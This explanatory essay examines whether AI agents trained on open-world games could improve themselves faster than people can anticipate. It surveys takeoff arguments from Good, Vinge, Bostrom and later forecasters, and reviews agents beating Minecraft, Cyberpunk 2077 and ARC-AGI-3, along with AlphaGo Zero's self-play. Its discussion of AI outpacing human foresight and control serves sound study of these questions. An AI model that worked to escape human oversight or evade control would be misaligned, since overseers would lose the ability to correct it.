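# Rapid self-improvement in AI and the limits of human foresight

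## The claim, step by step

"Takeoff" usually means a possible period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether it will happen, how long it would last, and whether people could tell what was coming while it was under way. One argument starts from open-world video games, in which the player moves freely through a large environment and chooses among many goals, with few fixed steps and little explicit scoring. According to this argument, an AI that plays such games well can learn new tasks by trying them, and an AI that learns this way may eventually improve faster than people can study it.

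An *agent* is an AI system that takes a sequence of actions towards a goal and receives their results as input. A program that plays a game is an agent, and so is one that writes code, runs it and fixes the errors.

*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error, in which actions that lead to reward become more likely. The system doesn't need to be shown the right move, as long as a person or program can score the outcome. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) points out that agents trained this way also shape their own experience, partly by repeating what already earns reward and partly by exploring for ways to earn more.

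*Recursive self-improvement* is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn contribute more to building the next ones. It does not require a single program to rewrite itself. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, count an AI that prepares better training data for the next generation of models as one form of it, and think this is plausibly happening already.

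### The argument and who holds it

1. Open-world games require the general skills of acting in an unfamiliar world.
2. An agent with those skills can learn new tasks from its own experience, without human examples.
3. Such learning speeds up, because it improves the learner itself or the research that builds learners.
4. People come to anticipate a system by observing and testing it, and that takes time.

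Conclusion: past some speed of improvement, people can no longer anticipate the system.

This chain is a reconstruction. No single author appears to have stated all of it, and some people who hold one step say nothing about the next.

The closest thing to a single source for the claim is *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Cotra and Narayanan published in April 2025. Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worries that AI companies will train systems on games, code and other simulated work until they can learn new tasks from very few examples. She suggests, for instance, that ten million runs through video games might cut the real-world data an AI needs to become a lawyer or an engineer from ten million examples to ten thousand. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. She also thinks companies may at first use such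 systems mainly for AI research. When the companies later used them in the outside world, people would encounter a flexibility that ChatGPT and similar systems had not prepared them for.

Cotra's account touches on every premise but is milder than the full argument. She treats games as one easy source of practice among several. She also expects measurement and openness inside the companies to help people see what is coming, whereas someone who fully accepted the argument's conclusion would trust measurement less.

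Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use games to gauge what AI still lacks in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *But aren’t there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?* acknowledges that in July 2025 AI systems struggled with Pokémon, which takes long-term memory and consistent planning. It adds that developers are working on those weaknesses, and that nobody knows what the resulting systems will be able to do, though they may be able to automate AI research. Agents have since finished the much larger games Minecraft, according to *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026), and Cyberpunk 2077, according to *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026).

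Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind make claims close to premises 2 and 4. They argue that a system able to surpass people in every area will have to create and test its own knowledge, because a fixed stock of human data cannot keep supplying new information. They call such systems open-ended and describe them as "increasingly unpredictable by design". But they say unpredictability is always relative to an observer, and they treat it as a design problem rather than the limit proposed in the four-premise argument, since they think developers should build only open-ended systems that human observers can still learn to understand.

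### Good, Vinge and Bostrom

The idea behind premise 3 is the oldest part of the claim. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

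Even if each machine can design a better successor, it doesn't follow that the improvements get larger or arrive sooner, since each could be smaller and harder to find than the one before. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which takes the danger seriously, notes that the assumption that feedback loops explode, rather than peter out, needs justifying. Much depends on whether doubling the research effort at least doubles the quality of the algorithms, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*.

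Good himself was not gloomy. He wrote that human survival depended on building the machine early, and that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, added a claim about foresight to Good's claim about ability. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence a singularity, "a point where our old models must be discarded". He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. As part of his evidence, he said that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate carefully had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". He expected the event to come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who caused it.

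Vinge's reasons only partly overlap with premise 4. Some are about speed. People can run through possibilities in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection can try them out, and he expected machines to outpace people by a similar margin. But he also distinguished a mind that merely runs fast from one that differs in kind, and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. If the difference in kind is what defeats human foresight, more time to study the system would not help much. Premise 4 attributes the problem to the time that observing and testing take, so slowing down or testing faster might solve it.

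The word "singularity" also has a stricter meaning in mathematics, where it can describe a quantity that reaches infinity in finite time. This happens under what Genewein and colleagues call hyperbolic growth, where the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. The argument about foresight requires only the loose sense, a point where our models break down, which Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) prefer in *AGI Safety Literature Review*.

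The philosopher Nick Bostrom put clock times on the process. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he sorted takeoffs by how long AI takes to get from human level to far above it. A slow takeoff lasts decades or longer, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. The classes differ in what people can do before the process is over: decades leave room to build new institutions, and days leave room for almost nothing. (Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defines a slow takeoff by how the world economy grows beforehand.)

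Recent estimates mostly fall in Bostrom's middle category. 80,000 Hours reports that few people still think an overnight takeoff is plausible, because experiments and training runs take time. It describes one camp that expects an intelligence explosion of 3 to 12 months and another that expects a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects that at full speed it would take a year and a half to get from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. These periods begin and end at different points, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. Still, if they are anywhere near right, the argument has to hold for changes that take months while people are watching.

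Some evidence suggests that months are a short time by the standards of current testing. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that annual assessments will be too slow to inform decisions if transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s. They add that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that systems score too high for the test to distinguish between them. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that institutions would also have no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. But having too little time to respond is a different problem from having too little foresight, since a regulator might know exactly what was coming and still need three years to pass a rule.

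### Three things to foresee

Anticipating a system could mean foreseeing how capable it will be, which actions it will take, or whether its conduct will be dangerous. Someone can foresee one of these without foreseeing the others. A visitor who takes a cab to the station in a strange city can be nearly certain that the driver will get her there, yet be unable to predict a single turn. Even if she knew his skill and his route, she would not know whether he will look at his phone at sixty miles an hour. If she takes a bus instead, she can read every stop off the timetable and still know nothing about how the driver copes with ice.

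AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, resembles the taxi. It won with moves that, as Hughes and colleagues describe, human professionals would have been very unlikely to choose. Anyone who had followed its progress could forecast the result of a game with some confidence but could hardly predict its next move.

This pattern has a general explanation. Everitt and colleagues adopt a definition on which intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", so to call an agent intelligent is to predict outcomes without predicting the steps towards them. Their review also describes Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that essentially any level of intelligence is compatible with any type of goal. If the thesis is correct, we could forecast a system's ability perfectly and still not know what the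 system will use it for.

How alarming the conclusion is depends on which kind of foresight people would lose. Failing to predict particular actions is ordinary and often harmless; people hire an expert because they could not work out for themselves what the expert would do. Misjudging a system's level of ability does more damage, since developers and governments plan safeguards around what they expect systems to be able to do. The worst loss would be the ability to tell whether a system will behave dangerously, which is the subject of Good's condition about docility. People might still be able to tell this even if a system's particular actions were proven unpredictable.

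### Where the objections bear

A critic can reply to premise 1, that open-world games require general skills, that mistakes in games matter little because a player who dies starts again. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, treats the consequences of errors as a dimension of difficulty separate from how easily developers can collect data, and thinks it explains much of where agents work and where they don't. An agent could finish a game through persistence without learning the care needed for work where mistakes have serious consequences.

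Narayanan's main objection is to premise 2, that an agent with these skills can go on to learn new tasks from its own experience. He argues that agents will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations, so they can learn no faster than those tasks can be done. Evidence could settle the dispute, because he grants that significant generalisation from games to open-ended work would count heavily against him. He would be most persuaded by an experiment that developed a real-world ability, such as drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client, mostly or entirely in a laboratory.

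Premise 3, that learning speeds up, draws the most objections. Everitt and colleagues summarise several from the computer scientist Toby Walsh. Self-improvement may meet diminishing returns or a hard upper limit, and growth that looks explosive on one scale of intelligence may look ordinary on another. Genewein and colleagues observe that frictions in finite systems typically bend such growth into an S-shaped curve well before any singularity, but say nobody knows where the curve would bend for automated AI research.

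In the scenarios modelled in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), superior intelligence speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.8 when the remaining problems are easy, because even an agent that acts at random soon finds something productive. The speed-up is large only when there are many possibilities and the results are noisy, and then the agent has to run experiments, which take time. This dilemma is a serious problem for claims that an AI could quickly invent new physical technology. It is less of a problem for claims about research that consists mostly of writing and running software, where proponents expect the self-improvement loop to be fastest.

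Even decisively refuting premise 3 might not remove the worry. Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* describes a type of AI, not yet discovered, that would need very little research and development to become extremely powerful. The takeoff would be sharp without recursive self-improvement, and nobody would have deployed a weaker version to learn from. The argument may not need the games either. According to Everitt and colleagues, Eric Drexler argues that an automated research process made of AI tools could become superhuman without containing an agent.

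Two replies address premise 4, that people need time to observe and test. One is that weaker systems will show smaller versions of each danger first. Narayanan expects this, and says that if no early warning comes, the most likely reason is that people did too little of the right kind of measurement. Cotra is less sure that the warning would arrive in time. The other reply is that the study of AI could speed up along with AI itself. Hughes and colleagues have some hope for automated interpretability, the use of AI systems to explain how other AI systems work. But they call it a sizeable challenge for these explanations to keep up with a system that keeps growing more complex.

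## What open-world games require, and how well AI plays them

Researchers have tested AI on games since the first checkers programs. Games cost little to run, can be restarted after any failure, and can be scored automatically. For most of that time, researchers used games like chess and Go, which have a single goal and a clear winner. *Lumine* (2025), a paper from a research group at ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, explains why they have turned to open worlds. Programs that matched or beat people at Go, StarCraft II and the old Atari games each pursued one well-defined objective in a closed environment, and their skill carried over poorly to anything else. According to NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, even changing the colours or positions on the screen can make a trained agent ineffective.

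Chess and Go can also be simulated faster and more accurately than most modern video games. Both players see the whole board, and the rules determine exactly what follows from each move, so a program can try out thousands of continuations before it moves. What counts as winning a video game isn't always clear either. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* gives the example of the western *Red Dead Redemption*. Its missions have definite outcomes, such as a stolen horse, but its larger aim is to live as a morally troubled outlaw, which has no clear winning condition.

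### What a Minecraft player has to do

A Minecraft player starts empty-handed in a landscape of blocks that the computer generates anew for each world. The game ends when the player defeats a monster called the Ender Dragon, but players don't have to pursue that goal. The 2022 MineDojo paper, which introduced a Minecraft test platform, listed killing the dragon from a fresh start as a moonshot goal. Four copies of Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon model did it in October 2026, and Faldor and colleagues describe it in enough detail to illustrate each of the skills involved.

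The player has to explore to reach the dragon, which lives in a separate dimension called the End. The portal to the End is in an underground stronghold that no map shows. When thrown, an item called an Eye of Ender flies towards the nearest stronghold. One of the agents threw two eyes from different places, sampled each one's flight every 50 milliseconds, and calculated where the two lines of flight crossed. That point was 43 metres from the actual portal room and 1.3 kilometres from the village where the team had its base.

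The player also has to set the intermediate goals. The agents' instructions about the game were one paragraph that named the dragon. Reaching the dragon requires Eyes of Ender, which are made from blaze powder and ender pearls. Blaze powder comes from monsters that guard fortresses in another dimension, the Nether, which the player enters by building an obsidian portal. A player who knows only that the goal is to kill the dragon has to work backward from it to the first tools.

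Faldor and colleagues count thirteen dependent steps from bare hands to the dragon. A player who succeeded at each step 90% of the time would complete all thirteen without a failure only about a quarter of the time, so how well the player recovers from failure matters a great deal in a chain this long. One agent burned to death carrying twelve units of blaze powder, and the team needed more than six hours to bring any back.

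Playing for a day also requires skill at managing memory, because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The agents compressed older material when it grew too long and kept notes, some of them shared, on what they needed to remember. Nineteen minutes into the run, one agent warned the others about a quirk in how their software crafted items. A function containing the fix appears in 655 of the programs the four agents later wrote.

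Reward is also scarce. A beginner who presses keys at random will almost never kill the dragon, so if that is the only reward, reinforcement learning has nothing to learn from. Many researchers have aimed for an easier goal, such as mining a diamond. DreamerV3 learned from scratch to collect diamonds by reinforcement learning, and Video PreTraining learned keyboard and mouse control from online videos and got as far as crafting diamond tools. The Gemini agents did not have to discover the route by luck, because the model had already learned a great deal about Minecraft from its training data.

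### Playing with some of the difficulty removed

Language models that finish games usually do so inside a *harness*, the software around a model that determines what it receives, what it can do and what it keeps in memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished a Pokémon game on 2 May 2025 after 813 hours, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Its harness turned part of the picture into text, and the harness's developer kept changing it during the run. A second run, during which the harness didn't change, took 406.5 hours. So the systems that Yudkowsky and Soares described that summer as struggling with Pokémon could finish it, but very slowly.

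GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, completed Portal in September 2026. Portal is a puzzle game, not an open-world one. The player goes through a fixed series of rooms and must find the way out of each. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes how an enthusiast known as CozyBlaze set up the experiment. The game paused while the model received screenshots and its character's position and worked out a sequence of inputs, which the software then played out. The run took 3,336 tool calls and cost $571 at list prices. With the pauses cut out, the highlights last about two hours.

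CozyBlaze says nobody should treat the run as a benchmark. The run does show that a general-purpose model can work through three-dimensional puzzles when it has unlimited time to think between moves. But Portal came out in 2007, and players posted solutions to every room long ago, so those solutions may have been in the model's training data.

In the Minecraft run, the researchers kept the clock going but removed the screen. The agents played through Mineflayer, a free programming library. An agent would write a short program, such as one to walk to a spot and mine all the iron within 16 blocks, then run it and read the text that came back. The library gave the agents the exact positions of nearby blocks and creatures, including blocks behind solid rock, and a plugin planned their routes. Faldor and colleagues say that playing from pixels, as the agent in Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025)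 does, remains much harder. They also chose Easy difficulty, on which monsters do less damage and hunger can't kill a player.

The team took 27 hours and 14 minutes. It wrote 2,783 programs, 22% of which ended in an error, and its members died 605 times. The median human player needs 45 hours, but the team's four agents played for a combined total of about 109 hours.

Progress was quick at first. The team had a portal to the Nether after 1 hour 42 minutes and opened the one to the End after 13 hours 17 minutes. Killing the dragon then took almost 14 hours, because it kept returning to full health. At about hour 21, an agent pointed out that the crystals on top of the surrounding pillars were healing it. The team destroyed all ten crystals and killed the dragon within about six hours. Any guide to Minecraft explains the crystals, so the model very likely had that fact from its training data,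 but the agents spent nearly eight hours in the End before they used it.

The October result comes from a single run, the first that Faldor and colleagues tried, so it gives no success rate. Two community projects had killed the dragon the month before, but they prepared more for their agents than Faldor and colleagues did. One gave a Claude Opus 5 agent 37 ready-made Minecraft tools, and the other used a world layout chosen for speedrunning, on the game's Peaceful setting.

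A sceptic could still reasonably reply that playing through Mineflayer turned much of an open world into programming, which the Gemini agents were already best at. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues argue that programming is itself a kind of game, with clear rules and immediate feedback, and that AI has mastered this one game because developers trained it so heavily on code.

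### Playing from the screen

Lumine, the agent in the ByteDance paper of November 2025, had no such help. It played in real time, looking at the screen five times a second and producing 30 keyboard and mouse actions a second. Its developers trained it on 1,731 hours of people playing *Genshin Impact*, a fantasy open-world game, then on 200 hours of play paired with instructions and 15 hours paired with written reasoning. Lumine finished the main storyline of the game's first region, Mondstadt, at roughly the speed of human players, who take about five hours. None of the earlier open-world agents in the paper's comparison had managed a task that takes a person more than an hour.

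The human recordings included much of that storyline, so Lumine's results elsewhere are more informative. In Liyue, a neighbouring region absent from its training, it completed the opening one-hour mission. It also played two other games without further training, finishing the opening chapter of *Honkai: Star Rail*, which takes about five hours, and a 100-minute mission in *Wuthering Waves*. Both games closely resemble *Genshin Impact*, and *Star Rail* comes from the same developer, though its turn-based combat is quite different.

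Lumine 2 went much further in December 2026. Zou reports that it finished the main story of *Marvel's Spider-Man 2* in about 23 hours and that of *Cyberpunk 2077* in 23.7 hours. The average player takes about 27.3 hours on *Cyberpunk 2077*, according to *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). The agent and the game ran together on a single consumer graphics card. Its developers trained it on more than 10,000 hours of play across 134 games, or about 75 hours per game. Lumine 2 also completed *Phantom Liberty*, a *Cyberpunk 2077* expansion that was not in its training data. Faisal notes that the developers published no success rates or retry counts, so it isn't clear how many failed attempts preceded each finish.

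A main storyline is the least open part of an open-world game. *Cyberpunk 2077* displays the current objective and marks the way to it, so a player who follows the story rarely has to decide what to do next. Lumine 2 had to see and react at the speed of the game, but the game's designers had already done most of the long-range planning. In Minecraft, deciding what to do next is most of the problem. The Gemini team had to plan for itself for more than a day, while its software handled perception. None of these runs placed all of these demands on one system at once.

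### Two meanings of "solved"

An AI could be said to have solved open-world games if it can finish a given one after whatever preparation its developers choose, or if it can learn an unfamiliar one in about the time a person needs. Togelius and his colleagues argued in 2026 that AI fails at the second, and that its famous victories in games have hidden this.

The paper describes limits in each of the main methods. Reinforcement learning takes millions or billions of simulated plays, and the resulting agent tends to be expert only in the situations it trained on. Planning by simulation works for chess but needs a fast and accurate simulator. Language models learn mostly from text rather than sequences of game states and actions, and they have no good way to build up knowledge over a long stretch of play. When they do finish a well-known game, they often rely heavily on software written for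 that game. Popular Science quotes the paper as saying that when a language model faces a game it has not seen, "the result is almost certain failure".

They propose testing whether an AI can play and win the top 100 games on Steam, the largest shop for computer games, or on Apple's App Store, with no training on any of them and in about the playing time a person would need. They call this a challenge that the field is "nowhere near solving and not even seriously attempting".

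The test rules out practice on the hundred games themselves but leaves the AI free to bring experience from anywhere else, including other games. This allows for the advantages that people start with. The paper stresses that a human player has years of experience with objects, and that designers build games around human intuition.

The current gap between AI and human players is harder to measure. Popular Science cites a curiosity-driven agent that may need four million key presses, or about 37 hours of play, to finish a game, and compares it with people, who usually grasp even new mechanics in under 10 hours. Finishing a game is different from grasping its mechanics, so these figures are a poor measure of the gap.

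### Small unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is the closest thing to an ongoing measurement of the second meaning. An agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions, but no rules, stated goal or running score. It has to work out what the cells represent and what counts as success by acting. The final score compares how many actions the agent took on each level with how many people took when they were also new to the game. A score of 100% means the agent completed every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

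At first the results supported Togelius's view. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports that the best verified score on the games that ARC Prize does not publish was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. Then, within weeks, several groups got far higher scores by changing the harness. OpenAI tripled its scores by letting its GPT-5.6 model keep its earlier reasoning and compress it when it grew long (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. NVIDIA (2026) built an agent system called AVO around Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30% without it.

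| 2026 | System | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | Standard | 0.51% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.78% |
| July | Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | Models write the rules as code | About 99% (public games) |
| August | Claude Opus 5 | AVO | 100% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Keeps earlier reasoning | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Keeps earlier reasoning | 100% |
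| December | Tufa Labs, competition winner | Its own, runs offline | 72.56% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports the November result, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives the competition's winning score.

Whether the model deserves the credit is disputed. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the harness, and the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% supports that view. But under the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's harness keeps the model's earlier reasoning available, and nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that it adds any information about the games. At a medium level of reasoning effort, Astra scored 38.6% with notes alone and 98.4% with its reasoning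 preserved. The same model learned the games badly when it lost most of its earlier reasoning, and about as efficiently as people when it kept it. ARC Prize adds that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels.

Zeng and colleagues' result is weaker evidence because they used the public games, reran any game where the first model scored below 80, and kept the better score. Even without their result, "almost certain failure" is no longer true of small puzzle games.

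ARC Prize says its ARC-AGI-3 games test exploration, building a model of the environment, setting goals, and planning, which are most of the skills that Minecraft requires. But the games are small. One grid has 4,096 cells, whereas Lumine 2 receives five screenshots every second, each with 921,600 pixels. They are also turn-based, so nothing happens while the agent is deciding.

### Large unfamiliar games

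There is less evidence about full-size games. *NitroGen* trained an agent on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games, which raised success rates in unseen games by up to 52% relative to models trained from scratch. An increase of that size would take an agent from completing, say, 25% of tasks to 38%. Training on many games helps with a new one, but a relative gain doesn't show that the agent plays the new game well.

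Faisal reports that Lumine 2's developers evaluated it on 35 games, 14 of which were absent from its training, and that it made hours of progress in each of those 14. That is far better than "almost certain failure", but it falls short of what Togelius and his colleagues ask for, since making progress is easier than winning. Lumine 2 did finish one unseen story, *Phantom Liberty*, but that story shares its controls, combat and general look with a game the agent had trained on.

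Zou's diagnosis is close to the critics'. Low-level control, meaning accurate use of the keys and mouse, is no longer the main obstacle. The recurring failures involve memory for what the agent has seen and *in-context learning*, the ability to learn from material in the model's input without any change to the model itself. These failures are unsurprising given how little Lumine 2 retains. It keeps the last 24 seconds of images, which at five a second is about 120 of the roughly 427,000 in the *Cyberpunk 2077* run, plus a few minutes of earlier reasoning. If it works out how a device operates in the second hour, it will probably have lost that information by the tenth.

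Togelius and his colleagues think that closing this gap will probably take entirely new architectures and ways of learning. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are some evidence against this view, because better record-keeping around an unchanged model greatly improved the results. Written notes also kept the Minecraft team going for more than a day. But reasoning and notes are text, which is compact, and nobody has yet shown that better record-keeping also works for an agent that has to remember what it saw.

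The first premise of the argument about self-improvement is that open-world games require the general skills of acting in an unfamiliar world. Lumine 2 finished one of the largest of these games with a memory that spans only minutes, so finishing a game is weaker evidence of those skills than the premise suggests. The next premise, about learning new tasks from experience, depends on the second meaning of "solved". AI systems now meet that standard in small turn-based games, but only partly in large ones, and mostly where the new game resembles an old one. Nobody has reported an attempt at the hundred-game test. Caution about AI's limits here may soon be outdated, though, since scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.51% to 99.9% in less than six months.

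## How an agent learns from its own play, and how fast

The argument's second premise is that an agent can learn new tasks from its own experience, without human examples. Programs have done this in board games since at least 2017. The evidence from open worlds is newer and weaker. In both settings, how fast an agent appears to learn depends heavily on how one measures speed.

### Three measures of learning speed

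*Sample efficiency* is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. *Clock time* is how long the learning takes from start to finish. Some learners, unlike people, can be copied. For them, we can also measure how much skill a group of copies gains in a given time when every copy receives what any of them has learned. This can be called *pooled learning*.

An AI system can have much worse sample efficiency than a person and still learn a game in less clock time. In an invented example, a person needs 20 hours of play to become good at a game and an AI system needs 10,000, so the system's sample efficiency is 500 times worse. But its developers run 1,000 copies at once, with the game's software at ten times normal speed. Together the copies play 10,000 hours in one real hour, which is enough for the system to become good at the game.

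In the 20 hours the person spends on one game, the system could learn 20 games. Because all the copies train one shared network, each of the 1,000 copies could then play all 20. A thousand people could also learn 20 games between them in that time, but each would know only one.

The example ignores the time it takes to train the network. It also assumes that learning one thing doesn't erase another, which can be false. When Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on gameplay to make SIMA 2, the model's score fell by about 15% on a set of competition mathematics problems and by almost 20% on hard science questions.

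Without the faster game software, the system would need ten hours instead of one, which is still half the person's time. Copies are much less useful when each attempt is slow and has to build on the result of the last. If one attempt takes six months and the learner needs ten in a row, five years will pass whether there is one copy or a million. Poor sample efficiency is therefore a much bigger problem in a hospital than in a simulator. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, give the example of a new drug, which needs real trials however well an AI designs it. They think such delays may provide "a natural brake on the pace of potential AI self-improvement". Narayanan's objection, that agents will have to learn many jobs by doing them inside real organisations, relies on the same delay.

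### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, learned Go entirely from its own play. The version of AlphaGo that defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had first learned from games between human players. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and a neural network with random settings, so its first moves were random. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe its loop of playing, searching and retraining in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

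The network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move and a forecast of who will win. Before every move, the program searches ahead by running 1,600 simulations, using the network's output to decide which continuations to explore. It then favours the moves the search visited most often, which are usually much better than the moves the network would choose by itself.

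At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner. Training then adjusts the network to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over many positions:

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

In this formula, which uses no human games, z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost, and v is the network's forecast of z, so (z − v)² shrinks as the forecasts improve. For each move a, π(a) is the probability the search assigns and p(a) is the network's own. The sum, with its minus sign, is smallest when p matches π. The last term keeps the network's parameters, θ, from growing too large, which discourages the network from memorising particular games.

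The retrained network then guides the next round of searches, making them stronger and giving the network better play to imitate. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, note that each round improves the program only slightly. The loop keeps working because the network plays much better with search than without it. The final network scored 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

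The first training run lasted three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version that beat Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0 in a match. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master used the same method but also drew on human games, and it had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

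This learning is extremely fast in clock time but very slow in terms of the number of games it needs. A person who played ten games a day would take more than 1,300 years to play 4.9 million. The program completed about 19 games a second, mostly by playing many at once. If a typical game has 200 moves, at 0.4 seconds each, then roughly 1,500 games must have been running at any moment, all of them training the same network.

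Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate expert human players. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first day of training. AlphaGo Zero also learned in a different order from humans, so the usual human progression would have been a misleading guide to its progress. After three hours it captured stones greedily, much as a beginner does, but it took far longer to understand ladders, a capturing sequence that beginners learn early.

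### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky had earlier debated the economist Robin Hanson about whether one AI system could rapidly outgrow the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) cited the program as evidence for his side. As he understood Hanson, an AI would have to acquire accumulated human knowledge piece by piece, which would prevent sudden jumps. AlphaGo Zero learned without centuries of human Go knowledge, and it was both stronger and simpler than its predecessors. One laboratory had built it without needing specialised parts from a wide market of suppliers.

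He emphasized how fast computer Go had improved. In about two years, it had gone from no program coming close to beating a professional to programs far beyond any human player. Yudkowsky's case for foom had rested mostly on AI that improves itself, but this progress looked like foom without any self-improvement.

Hanson replied that the dispute was about how fast one system could grow relative to everyone else across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy, not about single games. Computers have long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and AlphaGo Zero added another. He argued that most practical problems need complicated combinations of such tools, and that one new tool is little evidence of whether a few simple ones will ever be enough.

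Yudkowsky had already granted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo Zero was clearly not a general AI. If people's new defence was that the real world contains many facts that are hard to learn even for a very fast thinker, he wanted them to write down that assumption and watch for evidence against it.

Hanson was right that one game can show only a little. Researchers redesigned the program between versions, so the two years measure human research as well as machine learning. But Hanson also estimated that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries, which looks poor in hindsight. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo later commented, under a repost of Yudkowsky's piece, that much the same could be said of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a simple design with a lot of computing power beat more specialised systems.

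Those models also complicate Yudkowsky's reading, because they learned to do a little of everything from an enormous amount of human writing. AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples, but it taught itself only one game. By 2020, neither kind of program had shown that an agent could become broadly capable through its own practice.

### When nobody supplies the task or the reward

Go gives a learner a fixed goal, exact lookahead and a correct score for every finished game. In self-play, the opponent is always as strong as the player, so the games get harder as the player improves. Minecraft, by contrast, has no score that rises when the player gathers wood, and gathering wood doesn't get harder with practice.

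Google DeepMind says that reinforcement learning research had until recently mostly avoided the questions of which task to pursue and how to recognise progress towards it. Progress is hard to detect in commercial games because they rarely expose their internal state to outside software. To check whether an agent has crafted an axe, a researcher may have to write a program that looks for the right words on the screen. This takes manual work for each task, and it fails when the game doesn't display text about the outcome.

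David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, see the same gap between games and the rest of the world. They divide the field's recent history into an era of simulation, when agents mastered closed problems with exact rewards, and an era of human data, when language models became general by imitating people. They expect an era of experience next, in which agents learn mostly from the results of their own actions over months or years.

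"Welcome to the Era of Experience", by David Silver and Richard Sutton, argues that relying on human data limits what an agent can learn. If a person rates the agent's proposal before anyone has tried it, the agent can't learn a strategy whose value the rater fails to recognise. Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of the agent's actions. A cake recipe would earn its reward from someone who ate the cake, and a fitness assistant from the user's heart rate, sleep and step count. They also argue that a learner that keeps improving will outgrow any fixed procedure for making training data, whereas experience can get richer as the agent improves.

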